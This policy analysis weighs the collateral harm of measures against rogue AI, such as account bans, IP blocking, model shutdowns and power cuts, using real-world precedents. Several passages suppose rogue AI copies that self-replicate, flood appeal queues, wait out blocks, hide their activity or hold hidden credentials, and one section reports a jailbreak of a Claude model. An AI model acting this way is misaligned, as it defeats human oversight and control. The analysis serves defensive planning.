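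Banks also close accounts for reasons other than suspicion. The Treasury Committee's *New de-banking figures show more than 140,000 business accounts closed* (2024) found that eight banks had closed 2.7% of their small-business accounts in a year. At HSBC, one of the eight, about two thirds of the closures concerned dormant accounts or customers' financial viability, according to The Independent's *More than 140,000 businesses debanked by major lenders over past year*.

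Few customers complain to the official ombudsman. Which?'s *What is de-banking and could it happen to you?* puts complaints at 3,858 in 2023/24. That is equivalent to less than 1% of the 408,218 relationships that firms ended over financial crime that year, even though the complaints also covered other kinds of closure. Regulation Tomorrow's *Treasury Committee publishes information from FOS showing increase in debanking complaints* (2024) reports that the ombudsman sided with the customer in 36% of the cases it decided in the most recent year, up from 27% or less in each of the previous three. As with Anthropic, multiplying that 36% by all closures would give a large and quite unreliable number.

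British banks must now give 90 days' notice before most account closures (HM Treasury, *Bank Services*, 2025). But Which? points out that no minimum notice applies if the bank suspects fraud, so a wrongly suspected customer has the least time to find another account. An emergency campaign against rogue AI would presumably rely on the same exception.

### Who gets flagged

The FCA's *UK Payment Accounts Access and Closures* (2024) found that some firms turned customers away because of general concerns about a group they belonged to, or because checking them properly would cost too much. People without a utility bill in their name had trouble proving who they were. Some firms assumed that customers with learning disabilities could not manage an account. Charities struggled with requests for information and application forms that had no place for roles such as treasurer. In each case the customer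 was disadvantaged because the firm had only a thin or unusual record to go on.

Businesses lose their accounts more often than individuals do. According to the FCA's *UK Payment Accounts* (2023), providers in the middle of the range closed between 1% and 6.9% of business accounts in a year, compared with 0.2% to 3.4% of personal ones. Banks already treat business accounts with more suspicion, and a small firm that let an AI agent handle its purchasing would add machine-like behaviour. Users of shared connections would also be at a disadvantage, because Cloudflare's customers already limit traffic from shared addresses three times as often as traffic from unshared ones.

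It is less clear whether platforms also single out people for their politics. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Metas Willkür unterworfen*, reports accusations of censorship against Meta because its bans often hit queer and progressive accounts. The accusations may have some merit, but a list of known cases doesn't show whether such accounts are banned more often than others. The FCA looked into similar accusations against banks and found no evidence that they had closed accounts over lawful political views, though it cautioned that the banks' records were poor and that many files listed the reason only as "other".

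Suspensions can also harm people whose accounts were stolen. Athenia Rodney, who runs a Juneteenth group in New York, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had taken them over, according to Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*. A rogue population that used stolen accounts would create many such victims. The detector would be right to flag these accounts, so they would not count as false positives, but their innocent owners would lose them a second time.

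Getting an account back can also depend on journalists intervening, which they could not do for a million people at once. Rodney sent identity documents, complained to a federal regulator and wrote to Meta staff, but nothing worked until the New York Times intervened. The NZ Herald reported that an Australian mother spent more than a month appealing after her seven-year-old uploaded a video of his bottom, and that Google restored her account a day after a reporter asked about it.

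### What it costs to lose an account

Most wrongly suspended users probably lose a few hours. Others lose much more, because many services depend on one login. Mark lost more than a decade of emails, contacts and photos. Without his phone number, he could not receive security codes for his other accounts, so he was locked out of those too. The Australian mother could no longer see her work schedule or bank statements. A disabled Google account also cannot be used to log in to other companies' sites, according to Google's *Your account is disabled*.

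Small businesses may depend on their accounts to operate. One Canadian woman did her marketing and took bookings through Instagram until Meta disabled her page, according to CTV News' *Meta accounts being disabled for unclear reasons*. A couple in Portugal ran an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers on Facebook and Instagram, and Meta rejected their appeal after a week. The BBC also spoke to a man with advanced lung cancer who lost his patient support groups for 12 days. He said advice from these groups had changed some patients' treatment.

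The average cost per person therefore depends heavily on the worst cases. If one wrongly suspended user in a hundred loses $20,000 and the rest lose nothing, the average is $200. Michigan's refunds of $20.8 million come to about $470 per reversed finding, excluding any hardship people went through in the years before they got the money.

People are coming to depend on AI accounts too. The blog post *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately* cites reports of companies losing access to Claude across a whole organisation. One mistaken ban of that kind could stop the work of people whom no detector had flagged. Anthropic lets individual users banned for breaking its usage policy log in to export their data, and a similar option from Google would have spared Mark much of his loss. According to Pixel Envy's *From 2022, on Google’s Account Locking Practices*, neither father recovered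 his account, though one got some of his data back through the police.

### The platforms' case for speed

Platforms reply that delay also harms people. Jasper (2022), writing for Google in *How we detect, remove and report child sexual abuse material*, argued that detecting new images quickly makes it more likely that someone will find and protect the child. She added that about 90% of the images Google reports match known abuse material, that specialists check the new ones, and that false positives are extremely rare. In the Oversight Board's case, Meta left up two posts with a target drawn over a journalist's face until the journalist complained through employees she knew. Rogue AI might strengthen the argument for acting quickly, because a population of rogue AIs that doubled every three days would grow about fivefold during a week-long review.

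The claim about accuracy is hard to assess because a large share of flags can be wrong even when the false-positive rate is tiny. The EFF, a digital rights group, cites two small checks. LinkedIn manually reviewed 75 accounts it had reported to European authorities and confirmed abuse material in 31. Facebook studied 150 accounts reported for such material and judged that 75% had shared images without malicious intent, for example out of outrage or as a bad joke. The images may still have been illegal, since Facebook's result concerns motive.

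Meta defends its new AI tools by comparing them with human staff. A spokesman told the New York Times that the tools make 13% fewer mistakes and catch 10% more violations, and that older tools were responsible for the five bans the newspaper had asked about. That is an improvement if it holds up, but the comparison doesn't show how many mistakes the staff made. If the 13% figure is per decision, making 15% more decisions would be enough to raise the total number of mistakes, and AI makes decisions much cheaper.

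The stronger reply to the platforms is that speed matters for only some of the steps. Locking an account within minutes may stop an attack, but once it is locked, there is little urgency in deleting its contents or refusing a review. Michigan had no comparable excuse for rushing even the first step in cases where it accused people over benefits it had already paid.

Platforms have reason to be guarded about notices and appeals, because a detailed explanation would also teach evaders which signals to avoid. Attackers can also exploit appeal channels. Constantin notes that in May 2026 hackers used Meta's customer-service chatbot to attack 34,000 Instagram accounts.

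The number of cases is a weaker excuse. At 20 minutes each, about 150 full-time reviewers could have read every appeal that Anthropic received in the first half of 2026, while checking all 11.4 million bans in advance would have taken roughly 4,200. But rogue AI could file appeals of its own with almost no effort. If it filed 10 million, the same 150 reviewers would need more than twelve years to read them, and innocent users would wait in the same queue.

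## Blocking internet addresses and seizing domains

Suspending an account only works if the company that runs it cooperates. If rogue copies run on hacked servers, or at a hosting company that ignores complaints, network operators can still refuse to carry their traffic. The main danger is overblocking, where lawful sites or services become unreachable because they share an address, domain or provider with the target.

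### How an address comes to be shared

To open a website, a browser first looks up the site's name in the domain name system (DNS) and gets an address. It then connects to the server at that address and tells it which site to send. Because the browser specifies the site, one server can host thousands of sites at a single address. Firms often share an address, small ones because they rent cheap shared hosting and larger ones because they use a content delivery network (CDN), a company such as Cloudflare that delivers sites from servers around the world.

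Hardly any websites have an IP address to themselves. Habib, Singanamalla and colleagues examined ten years of DNS records in *On IP Addresses as Identifiers of Internet Users and Services* and found that fewer than 0.2% of .com, .net and .org domains did. Even among the million most popular domains, only 9% did. Van der Sar reports in *Growing IP Address Sharing Raises Collateral Damage Risks for Pirate Site Blocking* that the ten most heavily shared addresses together served more than 80 million domains.

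Households share addresses too, because IPv4 addresses are scarce and internet providers use carrier-grade address translation to put many homes behind one public address. Customers don't choose this and usually don't know about it.

*Detecting and Characterizing Massively Shared IP Addresses* (Hsu, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) measured how much traffic comes from such addresses. The combined traffic of many households rises and falls smoothly each day, while one household's traffic is erratic. The researchers therefore split each address's hourly request counts, taken from a large CDN, into regular cycles. They called an address "massively shared" if its strongest cycle lasted 24 hours and its three strongest cycles together explained more than 70% of the variation. They had to combine traffic from 45 to 160 single-subscriber addresses before it passed this test, so at least 50 to 100 subscribers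 probably share each massively shared address.

Only 1.6% of active IPv4 addresses counted as massively shared, but they produced 41% of IPv4 traffic. In Somalia, 62% of addresses did, and they produced 97% of the traffic. A defender who used the 1.6% figure to estimate how many bystanders a block would hit would be badly misled. If rogue copies ran on household devices roughly in proportion to ordinary traffic, about 40% of the copies using IPv4 would be behind massively shared addresses.

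### Address, name and registry

Defenders can block at three levels. In an address block, an internet provider drops all traffic to or from an address, whichever site or household it belongs to. This works even if the target has no domain name, and a rogue copy on a hacked server probably wouldn't have one.

In a name block, the internet provider's DNS server doesn't return the address for a particular domain name. Other sites at the same address stay up, but users can switch to another DNS server, and a program that already has the address doesn't need to look it up. Providers also apply name blocks unevenly. *Internet Sanctions on Russian Media* (2024) found some blocking of sanctioned Russian outlets in every EU country, but the extent varied by provider, and Austrian providers started blocking certain domains months late.

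Some internet providers can instead read the site's name as the browser connects and cut off only that connection. A newer technology, Encrypted Client Hello, hides the name from providers. The Spanish football league LaLiga cited it in court as an obstacle to blocking by name, so better privacy can lead blockers to return to the cruder method of blocking whole internet addresses.

The third level is the registry, the organisation that runs a domain ending such as .com. It can redirect or remove a domain, and everything under it, for the whole world. Users can't get around this by switching DNS servers.

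### Seizures and blocks from 2011 to 2022

In February 2011 the US Department of Homeland Security seized ten domains in a campaign against child abuse images. One was mooo.com, which a free service let people use for their own sites, with names such as example.mooo.com. Visitors to about 84,000 of these sites instead saw a notice that the government had seized the domain over child pornography. The department acknowledged the mistake. The domain came back after about two days, although some sites took longer to recover.

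Microsoft made a similar mistake in June 2014, when it took control of more than 20 domains belonging to No-IP, a company that gives customers a fixed name for a changing internet address. Two families of malware were using over 18,000 No-IP names, and a US court approved the seizure without hearing from No-IP first. Microsoft meant to filter out the malicious names and pass on the rest of the traffic, but its servers could not handle the volume. No-IP said 4 million names belonging to 1.8 million customers stopped working, or about 220 for every malicious one. Microsoft gave the domains back within days and later settled with No-IP. The seizure did hurt some attackers, and a researcher at the security firm Kaspersky said it had affected at least a quarter of the advanced hacking groups the firm was tracking.

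Russia's attempt to block the messaging app Telegram did more damage and achieved less. After a Moscow court authorised the block in April 2018, Telegram routed its traffic through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. The regulator, Roskomnadzor, then blocked ever larger ranges of internet addresses, about 18 million at the peak. Online shops, games and other messengers failed for Russian users, while Telegram mostly kept working. Roskomnadzor unblocked many of the addresses within weeks but did not formally lift the ban until June 2020.

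The two-day Austrian blocks in 2022 were a simpler mistake, because the targets weren't switching addresses. The list of pirate sites included Cloudflare addresses that thousands of other sites shared, and internet providers blocked both the pirate sites and the addresses.

### Italy's Piracy Shield

Since early 2024, rights holders in Italy have been able to submit addresses and domain names to Piracy Shield, a platform run by the communications regulator, AGCOM. Internet providers must block them within 30 minutes, and neither AGCOM nor the providers check the request first. On 1 February 2024, blocking one Cloudflare address made more than 40,000 sites unreachable from Italy. That October, a rights holder submitted a Google domain name that Google Drive and YouTube rely on, and both went down for several hours. Blocking by domain name can therefore also disrupt services that were not the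 target.

AGCOM does not publish the list of blocks, so Sommese, Sperotto and colleagues used a leaked copy for *90th Minute*, with 10,918 addresses and about 42,700 names. They checked it against lookup tools run by AGCOM and an Italian provider. They then searched DNS data on about 262 million domains, plus 1.8 billion names from security certificates, for anything else that depended on the blocked addresses and names.

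The researchers found 7,114 affected names that had never been on the list themselves. They inspected by hand the 1,931 that still responded as websites. They judged 510 to have nothing to do with streaming, including sites for a car mechanic, an accountant and a nunnery, and 617 to be streaming sites. They could not classify the other 804.

131 addresses, or 1.2% of those blocked, accounted for 508 of the 510 sites. Most blocks hit no innocent site that could be confirmed, but a few hit dozens, and the Cloudflare block in February 2024 hit tens of thousands. The average number of innocent sites per address is therefore a poor guide for a defender, and checking whether a particular address hosts many sites is much more useful. The count is also a minimum, since it mostly leaves out harm to services other than websites.

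The harm also lasted a long time. Sommese and colleagues found that affected domains stayed blocked for about 320 days on average. APNIC's *An Italian case study* (2025) explains that hosting companies recycle addresses, so a nearly permanent block eventually affects an innocent new tenant. At least 453 of the addresses were leased out after Italy blocked them, and 451 of those were still blocked in June 2025. A Portuguese hosting company rented one blocked address and noticed a problem only when it lost email contact with Italian customers. It asked for a replacement address without knowing that Piracy Shield was the cause.

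Piracy Shield started with no procedure for removing a block. Since October 2024, owners have been able to ask AGCOM to lift a block, which can take up to five days. But they first have to find out that they are blocked, and AGCOM has reportedly refused requests to see the list. By June 2025, only 152 addresses had been released.

### Match days in Spain

In December 2024 LaLiga and Telefónica's television arm obtained a court order that makes Spanish internet providers block addresses linked to pirate streams during matches. The blocks began in February 2025. LaLiga's president, Javier Tebas, reportedly said they covered about 3,000 addresses every weekend.

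The best measurement is OONI's *Collateral Damage of IP-Based Blocking During LALIGA Football Streaming in Spain*. OONI, a non-profit that measures internet censorship, compared volunteers' connections in Spain between January and June 2026 with connections from Frankfurt. It counted an address as affected if, within an hour, over 90% of attempts from a Spanish network failed while fewer than 1% failed from Frankfurt. It also counted addresses where volunteers on one network, Digi Mobil, received a fake security certificate, which showed that something had intercepted the connection. It then checked which of 9.2 million popular domains used these addresses.

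About 554,500 domains, or 6%, were affected at some point. The fake certificates revealed 7,334 of the 7,441 affected addresses, but only 10,759 domains used those, so failed connections account for nearly all of the affected domains. During most matches, blocking just 4 to 20 addresses was enough to affect more than 400,000 domains at once. The number of domains behind an address varied enormously by provider:

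| Provider | Addresses blocked | Domains affected | Domains per address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (main network) | 4,286 | 11,647 | about 3 |
| Cloudflare (main network) | 2,218 | 501,305 | about 226 |
| Squarespace | 1 | 18,592 | 18,592 |

These figures count domains and don't measure how many people were harmed. The list includes the Australian Senate's website, which few people in Spain would miss. It also includes the pirate sites and domains that may still have been reachable at another address. But OONI could detect a block only if its volunteers tested that address, so the true number of blocked addresses is probably higher. Cloudflare paid for part of the research, and LaLiga has questioned the method.

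LaLiga's anti-piracy blocks seriously harmed some people. A consultant in Alicante province had gone 115 hours without access to his own company's systems by October 2026 (Bustos, 2026, *LaLiga bloquea durante 115 horas un negocio en Alicante*). The following month, Telefónica's internet provider, Movistar, blocked its own customer support forum (Van der Sar, *Movistar Blocks Its Own Support Forum Under LaLiga Anti-Piracy Order*). The forum moved from Cloudflare to Amazon the next day.

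Unlike Italy, Spain limits how long the blocks last. Most providers imposed them shortly before kick-off and lifted them soon after the final whistle. A site owner might lose a few hours each weekend instead of most of a year, although a shop that does much of its business at weekends would lose a disproportionate share of its sales.

### Whether the blocks reach their targets

LaLiga has claimed that blocking cut piracy by at least 40%. TorrentFreak's *DDoS Guard* calls a cut that large unprecedented but not impossible, at least in short bursts. LaLiga reported that 38% of the piracy of its matches ran through Cloudflare in May 2025, so blocking all of that would nearly produce the claimed cut if no pirate or viewer found a way around the block. LaLiga has since obtained orders against two VPN companies, so some evidently do.

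In Italy, Sommese and colleagues tracked 6,630 blocked domain names and found that 4,039 (61%) later pointed to at least one address that was not on the blocklist. Some of these moves may have been routine. They also found no sign that Piracy Shield had blocked any addresses in IPv6, the newer and much larger address system, and nearly a quarter of the names began using IPv6 after they were blocked. They cite an earlier study of a Dutch block on The Pirate Bay that found no effect on the share of people using the site.

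A simple calculation shows how much depends on timing. Suppose that a target stays at an address for *m* hours after defenders detect it, and that a block takes *r* hours to start and then lasts *T* hours. The target is behind the block for a share

(*m* − *r*) / *T*

of the time, up to a maximum of 1. If it leaves before the block starts, the share is zero. A target that moves after six hours, with a half-hour delay and a 30-day block, is there for less than 1% of the time. For the rest, the block affects only bystanders. A two-hour block would have the target behind it throughout.

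Short blocks suit football because a live stream loses most of its value when the match ends, but a copy of a rogue AI could wait out a two-hour block and carry on. It may also be able to get around the block without moving its weights to another machine, by sending its traffic through a relay at another address. Blocking probably works best against something that many copies depend on and cannot quickly replace, such as a server that passes messages between them.

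### The case for blocking

Rights holders argue that they block because other methods fail. LaLiga sends notices to hosting companies and other intermediaries before it asks for a block, but a study it cites found that only 11% of notices led to a suspension, according to Piracy Monitor's *LaLiga recommends improvements to Dynamic IP-blocking proposal, which had failed*. LaLiga also accuses Cloudflare of using lawful customers as a shield, and says illegal broadcasts cost Spanish clubs €600–700 million a year.

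LALIGA (2025) adds that it works with technology companies to keep blocks from affecting third parties. Tebas has described an arrangement in which the network CDN77 cuts off the pirate stream, so LaLiga does not need to block the address. This works well when the provider cooperates, because the provider, unlike an outside network, can see which customer is the target. Cloudflare would presumably be quicker to help against a rogue AI than against a pirated match.

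Security teams have a stronger case for blocking addresses. Mail servers and company networks have long used blocklists such as those of Spamhaus, which tracks spammers and other abusers. *The Web is Still Small After More Than a Decade* (2020) examined five blocklists, one built partly on Spamhaus data. Almost half of the listed addresses hosted a single domain and fewer than 10% hosted more than 100, so the researchers considered the collateral damage from blocking them minimal.

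This is compatible with the finding that almost every domain shares an address, because most domains are concentrated on a small number of addresses that a blocklist can largely avoid. Blocklists are also usually voluntary. A company whose mail server rejects a legitimate sender loses a message it wanted, so it has a reason to choose a more careful list. LaLiga has much less to lose when it blocks a stranger's website.

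The 2020 study counted websites, but blocklists can also affect households. Giotsas and Fayed quote a 2015 warning from Ofcom, Britain's telecoms regulator, that listing a shared address as a source of spam could affect a provider's entire subscriber base.

The collateral damage from blocking whole networks depends heavily on which kind of network is blocked. *Evaluating Practical Enumeration and Blocking Attacks on the Snowflake Circumvention System* (2026) estimated what a censor would lose by blocking whole networks to stop Snowflake, which helps people get around censorship by routing their traffic through volunteers' computers. Those computers are scattered across many networks, much as a rogue AI population might be. Home internet providers carried more than 80% of the volunteers' computers but less than 10% of the popular domains at risk, while hosting companies carried under 15% of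 the computers and over 80% of the domains.

By this measure, blocking rogue AI on smart ovens and television boxes would do little collateral damage. But the measure leaves out the households, which could lose access to every service that applied the block. The researchers note that blocking home providers does other harm too, such as breaking direct connections between users. These would probably be the main harms of blocking rogue AI on home devices.

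### Why Spain and Italy persisted and Russia gave up

In Spain, opponents have failed to get the blocks stopped. The Barcelona court that issued the order refused in March 2025 to annul it, finding that the challengers had not shown specific, quantifiable damage to third parties. That is hard to show when the harm consists of many small losses. In October 2025 a committee of Congress rejected a non-binding proposal to end address blocking. On 27 November 2026 the Constitutional Court declined to hear an appeal from the security association RootedCON, according to Van der Sar in *Spain's Constitutional Court Won't Hear Challenge to LaLiga's Piracy IP Blocks*. The court did not rule on whether the blocks are lawful. The government and the judiciary have both disclaimed responsibility for the harm to third parties (Bustos 2026, *El Gobierno y el Poder Judicial se lavan las manos*).

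Incentives also favour the blocks. Telefónica sells the match broadcasts, helped obtain the order and is one of the providers that carry it out. The Spanish state owns about 10% of Telefónica. The people harmed by the blocks are scattered, many run sites abroad, and service returns when the match ends.

Italy's parliament passed the law behind Piracy Shield unanimously in 2023. One AGCOM commissioner called for suspending the platform after its big failures, but AGCOM extended it to live films and television series in March 2025. Keeping the list secret helps the platform survive, because a business that doesn't know why it lost its Italian customers won't complain to AGCOM. Writing on Techdirt in June 2026, Moody saw no sign that the government had heeded the criticism, according to *piracy shield*, the site's collected posts by Masnick and Moody.

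Blocks on domain names can outlive their purpose in the same way. In May 2026 a Paris court ordered DNS services to block six domains that streamed pirated tennis. Van der Sar, in *Inside a French Piracy Blocklist*, found that the list had grown to 118 domains and that nobody had removed any, even though two now belonged to the news site he writes for. The DNS service Quad9 decided to leave France rather than comply or pay a daily penalty, so its French users will lose the service.

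Russia's 2018 campaign to block Telegram disrupted popular services, but everyone could see that Telegram still worked, and officials kept using it. The ban had failed in practice by the time Roskomnadzor lifted it in 2020, citing the willingness of Telegram's founder to help fight terrorism and extremism.

The Russian government then looked for a way to block services with less collateral damage. A 2019 law required internet providers to install state-controlled equipment that inspects traffic and can single out a particular app. In an early use in 2021, Russia slowed Twitter by targeting the company's short domain, t.co, but also slowed unrelated sites whose names contained that string, such as microsoft.com. In August 2025 Roskomnadzor restricted voice calls on Telegram and WhatsApp, and in February 2026 it began slowing Telegram as a whole. By then it could target the app without blocking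 millions of cloud addresses, and the government was promoting its own messenger, Max, as a replacement.

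## Shutting down AI models, data centres and the internet

Blocking an address does not stop whatever is running behind it. To stop a rogue copy, a defender has to switch off the model or the computer it runs on, which innocent people may also be using. A developer can switch off its own model within hours, as Anthropic did in June 2026. Shutting down a data centre or a country's internet requires many more people to cooperate and does much more harm.

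### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which shared an underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing software flaws. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable that bypassed some of its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

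At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so it disabled both models for everyone that evening. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes this as the first time a government's intervention had led to the suspension of general access to a model.

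The government feared that people would misuse the models, and did not allege that either was acting outside Anthropic's control. The case is therefore useful evidence of how quickly a developer can shut down a model and what losses that causes, but not of whether a shutdown would stop a population of rogue AIs.

The government published neither the order nor its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says the order was most likely an "is-informed" letter. The Commerce Department can use these letters to tell a company privately that it needs an export licence for activities that may help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. The department has sent them fairly regularly to restrict chip exports to China, but never one this broad.

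The order did not apply to American customers, who lost access to the models only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to check users' nationality. Such checks would make a similar order less disruptive, but users would give up some privacy all the time to avoid a rare shutdown. The checks would also do little against a rogue AI using a stolen account that had already passed them.

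### What users lost and what they could use instead

Anthropic objected to the recall of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". That figure is the number of people who could use Fable, and few of them can have come to depend on it in three days. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that they could still use Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8. The software company Cosmic moved its customers' agents to Opus 4.8 automatically. According to Cosmic's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back*, those agents stayed on the older model after Fable returned unless the customer switched them back. Some users may therefore hardly have noticed the change.

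The formula for dependence, *C* = *U* × *d* × *v* × (1 − *a*), shows how much the older models reduced users' losses. Suppose 10 million people would have used Fable every day, each getting $2 of value a day, or $380 million in total over 19 days. If Opus 4.8 provided 90% of that value, users lost $38 million. If Anthropic had disabled all its models and competitors' models provided 60% of the value, users would have lost $152 million. If every developer had shut down its models at once, users might have lost nearly all of the $380 million.

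A shutdown aimed at rogue AI could easily be broader than the one in June. If investigators didn't know which model the rogue copies were running, or if the copies could switch models as easily as Cosmic's agents did, disabling only the newest model would achieve little.

Security teams had more to lose, because they wanted Mythos for the same ability that worried the government. Anthropic had earlier given 200 institutions in 15 countries access to a preview version so they could look for vulnerabilities, according to Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic's AI models further strains alliances* (2026). The government at first restored access to Mythos 5 only for American organisations. Anthropic was still negotiating access for its international partners when the controls ended.

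Foreign businesses also learned that they could lose a supplier overnight. Fortune (2026) described many of Europe's largest companies as collateral damage in a dispute between the US administration and an American firm. Four days after the order, the French prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, announced that the civil service would get a tool based on models from the French company Mistral. The Edge Singapore quotes him as saying that France could not rely on partners capable of cutting off access. His government had presumably been preparing the tool for some time, so the shutdown may have affected how he presented the decision more than the decision itself. Still, a loss of trust can outlast a shutdown, and the formula for dependence does not account for that loss.

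Customers who switch may also choose models that are harder to shut down. If a shutdown leads companies to use models they can download, no developer will be able to switch those off later. While Fable was offline, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 had the top score among accessible models on a test of multi-week tasks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*. GLM-5.2 is also the model that completed every step of self-replication in Zhou and Freeman's simplified tests.

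### The dispute over the order

The administration said little in public, but *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that it feared hostile actors could get past the safeguards. The fear had some basis, since Anthropic had called the first Mythos model too dangerous for general release, and only the safeguards separated Fable from Mythos. Kahn cites the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus, who argued that a company that keeps calling its own product a weapon should expect a government to eventually believe it.

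Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and exposed no ability unique to Mythos. In its tests, three less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and China's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

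Many security specialists took Anthropic's side. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, organised an open letter arguing that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders" without any real risk to justify it, as quoted in The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers*. More than 40 people had signed it by the Sunday after the order and nearly 150 by Tuesday, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). More than 30 people from industry and universities signed a separate "Free Fable" letter, which Defense One (2026) says also cited international competition.

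In the rule *p* × *s* × *H* > *C*, these arguments mostly concern *s*, the share of the harm that the measure would prevent. If attackers could get the same help from other models, disabling Fable prevented almost no harm, however dangerous that help was. If defenders lost more than attackers, *s* was negative. Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion and ran the tests itself, but it says that researchers at the Commerce Department's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The government could have argued that one bypass made others more likely, including some that would expose Mythos's full abilities. This would have been a better argument than the bypass itself, but the administration didn't publish evidence for it.

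For a rogue population, *s* would depend on where the copies run. It would be close to 1 if they all ran on the developer's servers, as in the Hugging Face incident, and close to zero if they ran from downloaded weights on hacked machines.

Some observers suspected a political motive. In February President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused the Pentagon's contract terms. Dean Ball, who briefly served in Trump's administration, wrote in a post on X cited by Kahn that he could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme hawkishness, and called it "cartoonish". The government kept its reasons secret, which made the suspicion hard to dispel.

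### The terms of the models' return

*Anthropic crisis talks with Commerce over Fable 5 ban* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials on 15 June. On 26 June the government allowed Mythos 5 to return for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day after a 19-day absence.

Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests, to recognise the technique Amazon had found. The classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases and sends those requests to Opus 4.8. It also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often, so some disruption to users continued after the shutdown ended. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users complained that the returned model refused to answer basic questions about biology. Tom's Hardware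 pointed out that Fable could still find the vulnerabilities and that a filter for one known technique does not block unknown ones.

Anthropic also agreed to give the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, share information about bypasses quickly, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. It began drafting a severity scale for bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale rates a bypass by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. Amazon's discovery would have scored low on the first criterion. An agreed scale might therefore have prevented the shutdown, or at least given the two sides a common standard for their dispute.

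Restoring the models was technically easy because Anthropic had only switched them off. If it had deleted the weights, it would have had to retrain the models.

### What a sudden loss of computing costs

Fable's users could switch to other models because the computers were still running. Turning off a data centre could stop a model, its substitutes and everything else that runs there. Accidental outages are the best evidence of how much harm that would do.

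On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, less than 1% of the world's total. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many machines by hand, and Delta Air Lines needed about five days to recover. An emergency shutdown could likewise keep causing harm long after officials lifted the order.

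Parametrix, a company that insures businesses against cloud outages, estimated that the CrowdStrike failure cost Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion. Health care lost $1.94 billion, banking $1.15 billion and airlines $860 million. Manufacturers lost only about $36 million, perhaps because a factory can keep working for a while when its office computers fail.

Analysts usually build such estimates company by company. A simplified version for one company is

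loss = *R* × *h* × *w* × (1 − *q*) + *E*

where *R* is the company's revenue per hour, *h* the length of the outage in hours, *w* the share of revenue that depends on the failed system, *q* the share of lost sales that the company recovers later, and *E* its extra costs, such as overtime and refunds. Suppose that a shop earns $1 million an hour, 60% of it online, and loses its website for ten hours. If half of the customers come back the next day, it loses $3 million. An analyst who forgot about them would say $6 million.

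Most of these inputs are guesses. Outsiders can measure how long a service was down, but they rarely know how much of a company's revenue depends on it or how many customers return. Recovery also varies within a sector. Delta put its own losses at about $500 million, well over half of Parametrix's estimate for all the large airlines combined.

Revenue is also a poor measure of harm to patients, because a hospital may bill for a postponed operation later and report almost no loss while the patient gets sicker. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully et al., 2025) reported disrupted services at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals, though CrowdStrike disputed the study's methods.

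Cloud outages have usually been shorter. On 20 October 2025 an error in the system that manages addresses for one of Amazon's databases disrupted its data centres in Northern Virginia for about 15 hours. Apps, games and banks around the world failed. Parametrix estimated the loss to American companies at $500–650 million. CyberCube, which models risks for insurers, put insured losses at between $38 million and $581 million. The top of that range is 15 times the bottom, which suggests how rough these figures are. Insured losses are smaller than total losses, because many policies pay only after an outage has lasted several hours.

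Defences against automated traffic can themselves cause outages. On 18 November 2025, Cloudflare's network failed after a file used by its bot detector doubled in size and crashed the software that handled customers' traffic. ChatGPT and X were among the services that went down. In an emergency, companies would change their detectors quickly on many networks, which would make such mistakes more likely.

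A wider shutdown would probably cause much higher losses per machine than the outages of 2024 and 2025, so its cost can't be estimated by multiplying the losses from those outages. They lasted hours or days, and most of the world's computers kept working, so staff could move services elsewhere, order parts and look up instructions. If all large data centres shut down together, companies would have nowhere to move their services.

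### Why cutting the power could fail

Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that there is no button for stopping an AI in an emergency, because powerful AI systems run across many computers.

A paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab examines one candidate, the electricity supply. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut an AI's power at sufficient speed. They put cutting the power last on a ladder of six steps, because it is the least precise and the most costly:

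| Step | Action | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor | Developer, or the company running the model | The AI hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2 | Disconnect it and revoke its credentials voluntarily | Developer or cloud provider | The AI has credentials that nobody knows about |
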